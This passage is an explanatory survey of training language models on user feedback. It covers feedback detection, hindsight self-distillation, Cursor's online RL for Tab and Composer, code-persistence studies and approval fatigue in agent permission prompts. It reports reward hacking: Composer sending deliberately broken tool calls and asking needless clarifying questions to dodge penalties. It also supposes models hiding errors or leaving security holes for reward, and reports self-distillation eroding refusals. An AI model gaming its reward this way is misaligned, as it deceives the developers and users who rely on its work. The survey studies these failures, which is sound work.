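These rates are too high to apply to all conversations. The LMSYS sample came from conversations in which Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already found feedback, and the WildChat conversations were long, averaging more than five follow-ups each. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues at Meta (2025) used GPT-4o to classify WildChat messages on a larger scale. It labelled about 45% of follow-ups as some kind of feedback and the rest as new requests.

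Part of the gap comes from what each team counted as feedback. In one example from Jin and colleagues, a user asked what wearing a hood meant in a fictional world, then asked how that world's social classes saw it. They count the second question as feedback on the first answer, though it could just as well be the next thing the user wanted to know.

Long conversations also contain more feedback because satisfied users leave early. Jin and colleagues found praise in only 1.25% of user messages and suggest that users often stop once they have what they need. But users also stop when they give up, so a developer can infer very little from the fact that a conversation ended.

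Liu and colleagues then tested whether GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, could find the feedback they had found by hand. They gave it whole conversations, along with instructions and examples. The model found 35.9% of the feedback (its recall), and 61.1% of the messages it flagged were feedback (its precision). At those rates, it would find 359 of every 1,000 pieces of feedback and flag about 230 other messages by mistake.

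People did much better on the same task. When two team members labeled the same conversations, their agreement on whether a message was feedback had a Cohen's kappa of 0.70, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4o-mini is also far behind current models, so a developer could probably get better results today. Developers who use replies to watch for harm would need better results, because a detector with this recall misses nearly two in three complaints.

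### Praise for the wrong things

The obvious way to train on replies is to encourage answers that drew praise and discourage those that drew complaints, but users sometimes praise answers the model should not have given. Liu and colleagues compared requests that led to praise, requests that led to complaints and random requests, 1,000 of each from both datasets. The requests that led to praise scored slightly higher than the others on an automatic measure of toxicity. When the team read some of them, they found users praising the model for going along with improper requests. In LMSYS, many of these users were trying to talk the model out of its safety rules and used praise to encourage it to go further.

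The evidence for this is thin. The measured difference was small, and the rest of the evidence came from reading examples that the automatic detector had picked. In the conversations that the team had labeled by hand, only about 26% of the messages the detector classed as praise were praise. In WildChat, the requests that led to praise were also the best written on average. Praise for bad behavior may therefore be a small part of all praise, but a model trained on praise would still learn from it.

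### Whether complaints help

Complaints seem more promising, because they can show what to fix. Liu and colleagues collected 20,000 conversations with complaints from each dataset and had GPT-4o-mini write a better answer to each request, once using the complaint and once from scratch. They then trained two older, weaker models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on the new answers.

Training on answers written with the complaint in view gave better results in three of four comparisons on MT-Bench, a test of 80 short questions. It gave worse results in all four on WildBench, which has longer, more complex requests from real users. Mistral trained on WildChat scored 31.8 on WildBench with these answers and 51.7 without them. Choosing requests that had drawn complaints did not help on WildBench either, since answers to randomly chosen requests worked at least as well. The simple method of encouraging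 praised answers and discouraging the others helped Mistral but lowered Vicuna's WildBench score with both datasets.

Liu and colleagues suggest that training on complaints teaches a model to guess at unspoken wishes. If a user asks for a chart and then for a label on the vertical axis, the model learns to add things that nobody requested. Guessing does harm on WildBench, where users already spell out what they want.

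In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue that the problem is how researchers measure the results. They started with complaints from real conversations and removed those that reflected only one person's wishes. For example, one person may ask for a pasta recipe and then say it should be vegan, while the next may want cheese. An AI filter classified 47.9% of the feedback as applying to everyone who asked the same question, and a human reviewer agreed with 86% of the decisions in a sample. So about half of the complaints were unsuitable for training a model that serves everybody, though they might help tailor it to one user.

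For 1,000 of the remaining cases, a large model (Gemini 3 Flash) and a small one (Qwen3-8B) revised the faulty answer both with and without seeing the complaint. An AI scorer that could see the complaint then judged whether each revision addressed it.

| Model revising the answer | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | AI judge picked the fixed answer in decisive cases |
|---|---|---|---|
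| Large | 70% | 89% | 34% of 215 |
| Small | 26% | 53% | 54% of 274 |

In the decisive cases, only the revision made with feedback fixed the problem. A second AI judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared the two revisions in each pair and should have chosen the fixed one every time, but for the large model it chose the unfixed one in 63% of cases. A developer who relied on this judge would conclude that the feedback had made the answers worse.

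There are three reasons for caution about these figures. The judge that compared revisions was not shown the complaint, so it had to find the fault unaided, while the scorer was told what to look for. The scorer was also not very reliable on real conversations. When a person checked 63 of its decisions, the kappa was only 0.24, so some of the "decisive" cases were probably not decisive. Finally, the scoring method favored revisions made with the complaint in view, because it graded revisions on whether they had followed the complaint.

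A second experiment avoids most of these problems. Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted errors in good answers to difficult questions, such as a reversed condition in a piece of code, and wrote complaints about them. People agreed well with the scorer (kappa 0.81). The large model fixed 86.3% of the errors without feedback and 95.6% with it. Feedback that explained the fix added about 9 percentage points for the large model and 32 for the small one, compared with about 3 and 10 for feedback that only marked the answer as wrong.

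The judge still picked the fixed answer in only 55% of the large model's decisive cases. Yet when the planted error was the only difference, it almost always preferred the original answer. It seems to have missed errors mainly when the faulty answer was appealing in other ways, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that revisions made without feedback contained more style changes.

Liu and colleagues' results show signs of the same problem. They used a reward model to compare GPT-4o-mini's two versions of each LMSYS answer. The version written with access to the complaint won 19% of the time when the reward model was given only the original request, and 48% when it was also given the complaint. Withholding the complaint from the reward model thus explains much of the poor result, but the version written with the complaint had no advantage even when the reward model was given it too.

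The two papers show that complaints often contain information a model would not have come up with alone, and that an AI judge that can't see the complaint measures its value poorly. Neither shows that training on complaints makes a model better for other people. Liu and colleagues tried this with mixed results, perhaps partly because an AI judge graded their benchmarks too. Don-Yehiya and colleagues (2026) revised answers but did not train a model on them.

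### Learning from hindsight

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) presents a form of self-distillation that works without the detector, judge or reward model. It relies on the fact that a language model can usually improve its answer after reading a complaint. The method trains the model to give the answer it would have given if it had known the user's next message.

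A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and gives every possible next token a probability. After the user replies, the method puts that reply into the prompt, labeled as a future message, and recalculates the probability of each token in the original answer. The signal for token $i$ is

$$A_i = \ln \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

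where $x$ is the conversation so far, $y_i$ is the token, $y_{<i}$ is the part of the answer before it, and $o$ is the user's next message. The bottom line is the probability the model gave the token when it answered, and the top line is the probability in hindsight. Training makes a token more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative.

In Kleine Buening and colleagues' example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants YES or NO as the answer. The model writes "YES, water is wet." and the user replies, "I said YES or NO only." To illustrate with invented probabilities, suppose the model gave "YES" a probability of 0.90, which rises to 0.99 in hindsight, and gave the comma after it a probability of 0.50, which falls to 0.01. The signal is $\ln(0.99/0.90)$, or about +0.1, for "YES" and $\ln(0.01/0.50)$, or about −3.9, for the comma. Training on these signals barely changes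 the probability of "YES" but strongly discourages the model from continuing after it. A thumbs-down would have counted against the whole answer, including the correct "YES".

The method also doesn't need a separate step to decide which replies are feedback. If a user asks for an email and then asks for 27 times 4, the second message barely changes the probabilities of the words in the email, so the model learns almost nothing from it. But a change of mind can look just like a complaint. When a user asked for a more formal version of an email, the signal strongly penalized words like "Hey" and "Just", whether or not the first draft had been a reasonable response.

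Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on 14,000 WildChat conversations from a subset that other researchers had selected for signs of feedback. They also trained one model on 14,000 conversations chosen at random. The table gives the results for the two Qwen models, in percent.

| Test | Qwen3-8B before | After selected conversations | After random conversations | Qwen3-4B before | After selected conversations |
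|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 | 37.9 | 46.1 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 | 81.9 | 83.2 |
| Arena-Hard (math and coding) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 | 9.0 | 7.8 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 | 8.0 | 7.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 | 58.1 | 58.0 |

With the selected conversations, the only clear loss was Qwen3-4B's 1.2-point drop in math and coding. The other two models, both versions of Olmo3-7B, made mostly small gains. Every model improved on IFEval, which uses a program to check whether answers follow instructions, so the gains don't depend entirely on the preferences of the AI judges that grade AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard.

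These results are more impressive because the conversations were off-policy, meaning that the users had been replying to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rather than to the models in training. When Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B only to imitate the logged answers, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9. The benefit must therefore have come from the users' replies and the model's reading of them.

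### Meta's method

Jin and colleagues turn conversations into pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, in two ways. When a user asks again and gives feedback, the model uses that reply to rewrite its earlier answer, and the rewrite becomes the preferred answer. When there is no feedback, the model writes 64 answers to the same request. A reward model scores them using a short description of the user's tastes, which a language model wrote from that person's past conversations. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form the pair.

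The model then learns from the pairs by direct preference optimization, which uses the Bradley–Terry formula without training a separate reward model. In place of a reward model's score for an answer $y$, it uses

$$r(y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x, p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x, p)}$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before training, $p$ is the description of the user, and $\beta$ controls the strength of the effect. Training raises this score for the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

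Jin and colleagues started from Llama 3.1 8B, an older Meta model, and compared each method with a version that didn't use information about the user. The middle column shows how often an AI judge, told about the user's tastes, preferred the model's answer to ChatGPT's original answer.

| Training | Preferred to ChatGPT's answer | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 20.9% |
| Rewrites without the user's feedback | 46.3% | 34.7% |
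| Rewrites with the user's feedback | 52.0% | 35.2% |
| Reward model that ignores the user | 47.9% | 77.0% |
| Reward model that considers the user | 51.3% | 77.9% |

Most of the improvement required only the users' requests. Rewriting without feedback produced 13.8 of the 19.5 points gained in the middle column and nearly all of the gain on AlpacaEval. The feedback added the other 5.7 points, on a test that gives higher scores to answers that suit the individual user. Ten people who compared answers without knowing which model wrote them also preferred the two trained models to the original Llama, 72.6% and 74.0% of the time, but that comparison doesn't show how much of the preference was due to the feedback rather than the extra training.

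This may understate how useful the feedback was. To avoid training on ChatGPT's writing, Jin and colleagues replaced its answers in the logs with ones from Llama. The users' complaints were about the original answers, so some of them must not have applied to the replacements.

Jin and colleagues discarded any rewrite that their reward model scored below the original answer, along with pairs that seemed to come from unclear requests. Rewriting raised the result on the user-based test by 23.4 points with these filters, but by only 2.5 without them. The method therefore relies on a reward model trained on other preferences to select among the changes users propose. A wider range of users also helped, as conversations from 1,268 people produced a better model than a similar amount of data from ten.

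The same method raised Llama's average on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%, but the "users" in that experiment were simulated. They pointed to the first wrong step in a math solution, which human annotators had already marked. An ordinary user who needs help with a math problem may not be able to find the mistake.

Other work also suggests that feedback from conversations is useful but noisy. *WildReward* (2026) reports that a reward model trained on real conversations matched or beat conventional ones without any annotated pairs of answers. But *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which trains chat models for a live product, uses predictions of user behavior only as a secondary reward. It reports that these signals stayed noisy despite extensive filtering, and its main reward comes from preference data whose quality the developers can control.

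### When the user is wrong

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, the model answers Canberra, and the user replies that it's Sydney. In self-distillation, what the model learns depends on how much the reply changes the probability it assigns to its original answer. If the probability of "Canberra" hardly changes, no harm is done. If it falls from 0.95 to 0.40, the signal is $\ln(0.40/0.95)$, or about −0.9, and training makes the right answer less likely for the next person who asks. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealized assumptions, training on their signal amounts to maximizing the satisfaction of the user who replied. Optimizing for user satisfaction was also the problem with the thumbs ratings in the GPT-4o case.

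*Not One Belief* (2026) found that challenges with no supporting content made models abandon correct answers but did not lead them to repair wrong ones. When a user named a different answer to a short factual question, almost all of the persuasive effect came from that answer rather than from the user's disagreement. According to *Room to Reconsider* (2026), the outcome depends on how much the model is allowed to write before it settles on an answer, and a bare challenge can prompt real self-correction if the model can reason first. Self-distillation doesn't allow this, because it only recalculates the probabilities of an answer that already exists.

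Training the model to ignore pushback would be a poor remedy, since most useful feedback is pushback. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes users who only insist from users who offer evidence, and warns that methods that stop a model from giving in to insistence can also impair its response to evidence. A developer could apply the same distinction to the data and train only on complaints that include a reason or correction someone can check. Jin and colleagues' filter also offers some protection, as long as the reward model's judgment is more accurate than the user's.

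Users' politeness can also make failures look like successes. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) simulated small models that worked by day and trained every night on the attempts that seemed to have gone well. In an online shopping task, one version used a separate model to judge success from the user's reactions. This model mistook polite surrender, such as "Thank you so much for trying! I'll look on my own", for success, and three of the five runs collapsed after the first night's training. An improved version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. Four of its five runs stayed close to the results of training on true outcomes for two weeks, but they had few examples to learn from and slowly declined. By day 60 they were no better than models that judged their own work.

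Interpreting users' reactions correctly doesn't help if the users don't know what happened. In Kongsilp's customer service task, the simulated customers saw the conversation but not the company's database, so they couldn't tell whether the agent had done what it promised. The reader interpreted their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it chose for training were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. Across 97 two-week runs of the shopping task, runs with a larger share of failures among their training examples tended to end worse (a rank correlation of −0.81).

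Even when a user approves of safe answers, a model can become less safe if it repeatedly trains on its own reactions to that feedback. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) used a set-up much like Kleine Buening and colleagues'. Qwen3-14B answered 20 harmful requests that it already handled safely, and a simulated user accepted and praised its refusals. After repeated rounds of training, the model's compliance with harmful requests on a separate test rose from 31% to as much as 55%. In a variant, the model wrote its training answers with extra text already attached to the request. Compliance then reached 64% when the text was a general recommendation from the simulated user, and 97% when it was always the word "Excellent".

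Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspect that the added text slightly changes the first few words of an answer, where much of a model's safety training takes effect, and that each round enlarges the change. Their figures are close to a worst case, because they trained on the same few requests many times and reported the round with the most damage. Randomly chosen harmless requests did not produce the effect in early trials. But Kleine Buening and colleagues did not test whether a model still refuses harmful requests, so developers who use the method on live conversations would need to check this after every round of training.

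## Training on what users accept, keep or undo

Programmers judge suggested code all day by keeping or deleting it. Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, trained two of its models on these judgements while the models were in use. SpaceX has since acquired the company, as Cursor (2026) announced in August. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the editor is now Grok Build.

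### When a suggestion is worth showing

Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit. It runs whenever the user types a character or moves the cursor, handling more than 400 million requests a day. The user accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) describes how the company trains on these choices.

Wrong suggestions break a programmer's concentration, and sometimes nobody could know what the programmer will do next. One remedy is a filter that hides suggestions the user will probably refuse. By Jackson and colleagues' account, GitHub Copilot, a rival assistant, had one in 2022. It scored each situation on 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Cursor chose to train Tab itself to hold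 back. In the company's simplified example, the model gets a reward of 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and 0 if it shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, showing the suggestion earns on average

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

At $p = 0.2$ the average reward from showing a suggestion is −0.05, so the model does better by showing nothing. At $p = 0.4$ it is +0.15, so the model should show the suggestion. The two options break even at $p = 0.25$. Developers can set any threshold $t$ by giving a reward of $1-t$ for an acceptance and $-t$ for a rejection, so their choice of $t$ reflects how annoying they judge an unwanted suggestion to be. With a threshold of 0.25, one accepted suggestion makes up for three rejected ones.

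The simplified reward is the same whether a user accepts a closing bracket or ten useful lines. A bracket that 95% of users accept gets an average reward of 0.70, while a ten-line function that 35% accept gets 0.10, so a model could score well by suggesting mostly trivial things. Cursor's real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and the possibility of jumping to other places in the code, but Jackson and colleagues don't give the formula.

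Tab learns by a policy gradient method, a kind of reinforcement learning in which the model varies its behaviour at random and training reinforces whatever earned a high reward. The standard formula for the direction of change is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big]$$

where $J$ is the average reward, $s$ is the state of the user's code, $a$ is the model's action, $R$ is the reward, and $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ takes that action.

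The average in this formula covers actions by the model in training, which is why on-policy data matters. Suppose an old version kept suggesting that users delete certain variables, users refused, and an update stopped those suggestions. The old log would contain many refused deletions but nothing about what the new version suggests instead. Cursor therefore has to release each version to users before it can work out the next improvement. In 2025, releasing a version and collecting the responses took 1.5 to 2 hours.

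The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If the 28% is relative, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1%, because 0.79 × 1.28 is 1.01. The table shows this for a hypothetical case in which users accepted 30% of the old model's suggestions.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions shown | 1,000 | 790 |
| Accepted | 300 | 303 |
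| Not accepted | 700 | 487 |

On these numbers, users got about as much help as before with 30% fewer unwanted interruptions. That is an improvement, but it came from the model learning when not to suggest anything, so it doesn't show that the code got better.

Developers also have to decide what counts as a rejection. In RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025), an open reproduction of Cursor's method, the editor reports a rejection if the user makes some other edit or doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds. A user who reads slowly, or who likes the suggestion but types it out by hand, would count as rejecting it. RLinf had too few live users to test this and used an AI judge instead, so the large gain in score doesn't show whether programmers would have accepted more suggestions.

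### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer is Cursor's coding agent, which searches a project, edits files and runs commands to complete a task. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor trains it on live use. The editor records how people respond to the current version, across interactions totalling billions of tokens. Cursor turns these responses into rewards and uses them to adjust the model's weights. It then runs the new version through a set of tests, including its own CursorBench, and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day.

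Most training of coding models takes place in simulated projects. Jackson and colleagues point out that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it, and live training removes the need to simulate either. A model can also sometimes tell that an environment is fake and will try out tricks there to get a better reward, according to Cursor's Federico Cassano in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*.

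A fast cycle keeps the data on-policy or nearly so. Even with such data, Composer's rewards are noisy, and Cursor needs large batches to see any progress. Jackson and colleagues warn that older data would make training more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the measure of agent edits that persisted in the user's code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Cursor gives no margins of error for these figures. Responses also arrived 10.3% faster, which may have pleased users by itself. The test shares a weakness with OpenAI's tests of the GPT-4o update, because it measures the kinds of user response that Cursor trains on. A larger share of edits would also persist if a model attempted only safe ones.

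### Two holes in the reward

Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a clarifying question, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made and code it didn't write couldn't count against it. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, so a single needless question could easily look like good behaviour. Tab also gets no reward for staying silent, but making a suggestion becomes the better choice once its chance of acceptance passes 25%. Composer's incentive to hold back never reversed, because of what Jackson and colleagues call a quirk in its reward, and its editing rate would have fallen steeply without a correction. Staff noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the editing rate.

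The other case involved tool calls, the instructions an agent sends to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally left examples with invalid tool calls out of the training data. Composer learned to send a broken call on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task, because it then never received a negative reward. Broken calls could become more likely without being rewarded, because each penalty for a failed attempt made similar genuine attempts less likely, and the probabilities of all the model's possible actions add up to 1. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls in the data as negative examples. Jackson and colleagues don't say how they discovered the problem.

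Discarding bad records from a fixed dataset is usually harmless. But when the model produces the records itself, it can learn to produce the kind that developers discard. Developers should therefore track how many interactions each filter removes and whether that number rises during training.

### What live users catch

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but also easier to catch. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but users with work to finish are less forgiving, so each attempted hack becomes in effect "a bug report". The researchers add that if the reward captures what users want, a model that scores higher must be better. That is true by definition, but Composer's reward had two loopholes.

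The argument is most convincing for tricks that inconvenience the user immediately. A broken tool call holds up the task, and a needless question wastes the user's time. Yet Composer learned both while real people were using it. Cursor explains how it found the problem in only one case, and there the clue was how often the model made edits, not a user complaint.

Microsoft's experience with Copilot also suggests that data on user behaviour can fail to reveal visible faults. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a model that wrote the right code but inserted it in the wrong place, for example putting a password field before the email field when the user was adding it after. Staff found these errors by using the model themselves. Neither the online experiments nor the prepared tests then available had revealed them. The team responded with 19 test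 cases for recurring failures like this one, and now checks candidate models against them before trying the models on users.

Users are even less likely to catch a trick that causes problems later or for someone else. A model could suppress an error message so that a faulty program appears to run, or write code that handles only the cases in the user's tests. It could leave a security hole, or duplicate a function that a colleague will later have to fix in two places. The user keeps the code in all of these cases, and the reward goes up. A model might also earn more reward by making its edits tedious to read, since people rarely delete code they haven't looked at.

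### What acceptance measures

Microsoft's team tested whether acceptance depends on more than the quality of the code by changing how the editor displayed suggestions while keeping the model fixed. They also replaced two models with a single one, leaving out most of the display changes they had designed for it. The table shows the changes per user, with "no clear change" where the difference was not statistically significant.

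| What changed | Accepted suggestions | Dismissed suggestions | Accepted text still there after 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editor waits for the full suggestion before showing any of it | −10.2% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Editor stops showing ignored suggestions again in another form | No clear change | −22.4% | No clear change |
| One model replaces two | No clear change | +12.2% | −13.3% |

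In the first two experiments the model was identical, so acceptances and dismissals partly measured timing and annoyance. A developer who trained on them without recording how the editor displayed each suggestion would mistakenly attribute the interface's effects to the model. In the third experiment, users accepted about as many suggestions as before but ended up with less of the suggested text, which a count of acceptances would not have shown.

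Some acceptances may be accidental. When Microsoft surveyed its own heavy users, six of the 16 who suggested improvements or described problems mentioned friction with the editor, including suggestions that intercepted the Tab or Enter key. If a programmer presses Tab to indent a line and gets a suggestion instead, the log still records an acceptance.

Checking what remains a little later removes many of these accidents. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that a new Copilot model raised accepted and retained characters by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. But retained characters measure volume, so longer suggestions can raise the figure even if users keep the same share of each one.

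Rejecting output also takes more effort in some products than in others. A programmer can reject an inline suggestion by continuing to type. When an agent has changed several files, the programmer has to read the changes, find what is wrong and undo it, and may keep a mediocre result to avoid that work. Whether the changes are kept then partly measures how much effort the user was willing to make, as approvals do when an agent asks for permission to act.

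Microsoft used live behaviour mainly to test its model. It trained the model on pass-or-fail grades from an AI judge and then checked candidates on users, so the test was more independent of the training than in Cursor's case. Live behaviour still had some influence on the final model, because the team put forward 24 candidates for live experiments and chose between them partly on the results. Dismissals were 10% lower with the final version, which included all the display changes, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of measures tested.

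### Whether code that lasts is good code

Several studies have followed AI agents' code after programmers merged it into a project's main version. Acceptance of this code is more likely to indicate quality than acceptance of Tab's suggestions, because the agents' contributions are larger and have often been reviewed.

*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) tracked 182 open-source projects for about a year. Agent-written lines were about as likely to be changed or removed as human-written ones, but more of the changes to agent lines were bug fixes. Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agent lines and 2.7% of human lines. Overall, agent lines needed corrections at a 49% higher rate. Scanning software also found 1.5 times as many serious security weaknesses per line in agent code as in human code.

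Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, studied 215 projects and also found that people did not change agent code sooner than human code. Supervised agents' code lasted longer than human code when every contribution counted equally, but the difference disappeared when every line counted equally. In their example, 99 contributions of 10 lines each stay untouched while someone reformats a single contribution of 10,000 lines, which changes 91% of the lines but only 1% of the contributions. A developer who uses persistence as a reward must also choose between counting lines and counting contributions, and a reward based on lines would mostly reflect a few very large edits.

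The evidence on bugs is less settled than Xia and Miller's figures suggest. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) applied five published study designs to its own data and found that each result could change with a single choice of method. Xia and Miller's result on corrections depended on how software sorted later changes into bug fixes and other work. Sorting by keywords agreed poorly with human readers (a kappa of 0.38), while language models agreed with them about as well as a second person did (0.69 to 0.72). Xia and Miller used rules, with a language model for unclear cases, and their sorting agreed closely with one author's labels on 100 changes. Their security findings don't depend on this sorting, though security scanners also raise false alarms.

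If the bug figures are accurate, about 40 of every 1,000 merged agent lines will need a bug fix within six months. Copilot's retention measure stops after five minutes, and Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so both would count nearly all of those 40 lines as successes. Waiting longer would catch more of the bugs but would also pick up many changes unrelated to quality, because programmers rewrite good code to add features or tidy a project.

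It would also add changes that no person decided on. In Xia and Miller's data, agents made nearly half of the changes that removed or replaced an agent-written line. If a developer treats each of these as a user's rejection, one model's output becomes the label for another's, without the human judgement that made the data worth collecting. Logs therefore need to record who or what made each change.

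Acceptance may also mean less when nobody has checked the code. Xia and Miller found that agent code needed more later work, relative to human code, in projects that merged more contributions without review. Each increase of 10 percentage points in the share of unreviewed merges was associated with about 6% more of this work, though this doesn't show that skipping review caused it.

### Learning from the user's own version

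Accepting or rejecting a suggestion gives the model one bit of information, whereas the code a user ends up keeping can show what the model should have written. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) used this code to train the completion model in CodeBuddy, Tencent's coding assistant. When the model makes a suggestion, their system records the text just before and after the cursor. It tracks the code between these two points until the user moves to another file or changes the surrounding text, then treats whatever is there as the right answer. A language model trims this to the next logical step, such as one line or function call, and another check removes passwords, invalid code and personal data.

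Training on 50,000 such examples, with repeated improvements to the process over five months, raised the acceptance rate among Tencent's own programmers from 25.7% to 35.7%. Among outside users it rose from 25.0% to 37.6%, so the model had not just learned one company's habits. But as with Tab, the amount of useful code did not increase as much as the acceptance rate. The share of internal users' code that came from the AI rose only from 35.2% to 38.3%.

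The model should often suggest nothing, so Dong and colleagues also included examples with no suggestion, but too many of these made it suggest too little. With 50,000 examples, one empty example for every ten others worked best. They also warn that the final code may be a "compromise", such as a quick workaround the programmer meant to replace. A model trained to reproduce that code would learn the workaround as the correct answer.

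Both companies want to extend these methods to agents that work for longer. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback on such work to be rarer but clearer, because the user will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. Dong and colleagues worry more about how to tell which of an agent's many actions led to the result. A finished result is also harder to inspect than one edit. If an agent works for six hours and the user keeps what it made, the developer gets one favourable label for hundreds of decisions, most of which the user may never have seen.

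## Asking users to approve an agent's actions

Permission prompts are the most direct way to build oversight into everyday use, because the user's answer records a judgement and also decides whether the agent goes ahead. A prompt may also be the only human check an action gets. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), less than 0.01% of AI agent activity reaches dedicated human safety review.

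Users must answer an approval prompt, but they can do so without reading it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that users have to pursue their own goals while checking that each of the agent's steps is accurate and safe. Most steps are routine, and clicking "approve" gets the work moving again. After many such prompts, users pay less attention, which is called approval fatigue. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported a 93% approval rate in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. By August, the company was reporting 97%.

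Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading them. Finding out requires showing people a request they ought to refuse.

### One dangerous command among the routine ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the command did no damage.

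Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic put the same commands through auto mode, in which a classifier takes over most of the approving. The classifier is an AI model that allows or blocks each action. Auto mode blocked 937 of the commands, or 89%, and did equally well in long and short sessions.

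Fatigue during the session explains only part of the testers' poor result, because about 83% approved the dangerous command even when it appeared early. They may have already had a habit of approving prompts from other work, or they may not have understood what the command would do. Either way, showing people fewer prompts would not be enough to make them good reviewers.

The testers also added very little to the classifier. They refused only six commands that it allowed, while it blocked 800 that they approved. If either could have blocked a command, the two together would have stopped 943 (89.6%), barely more than the classifier alone. reCAPTCHA used people where software failed, but these testers refused only 5% of the 116 commands the classifier missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked.

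The experiment has several limits. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so a careless approval didn't harm them, and people may check more carefully when their own files are at risk. On the other hand, knowing about the evaluation could have made the testers more careful. All of them were doing coding work. Anthropic was evaluating its own product, in the announcement that made it the default, and doesn't say how often the testers refused safe commands.

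Its data from real use show a similar pattern. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode, and an AI model graded the harm. The programmer Simon Willison, who has long warned about the security of coding agents, agreed in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make them safe. But he noted that the classifier still let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

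Developers' own accounts of their habits fit the experiment. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 software practitioners about permission requests, and 48% said they read them carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. About a third said they had become less careful over time.

Reviewing code carefully or knowing the risks doesn't seem to do much to stop users from approving actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, 64% of whom often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. It was 70% among developers who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents and 43% among those who reported none, and this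 gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents. Warning users about the dangers therefore seems unlikely to help much.

### How little an approval says

Suppose that one in every 100 actions an agent proposes is dangerous. The experiment gives the chance that a person approves a dangerous action as 86.4%. The 97% approval rate among real users can stand in for the chance that a person approves a safe one, since nearly all real requests are probably safe. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an approved action is dangerous is

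$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.864}{0.01 \times 0.864 + 0.99 \times 0.97} \approx 0.009$$

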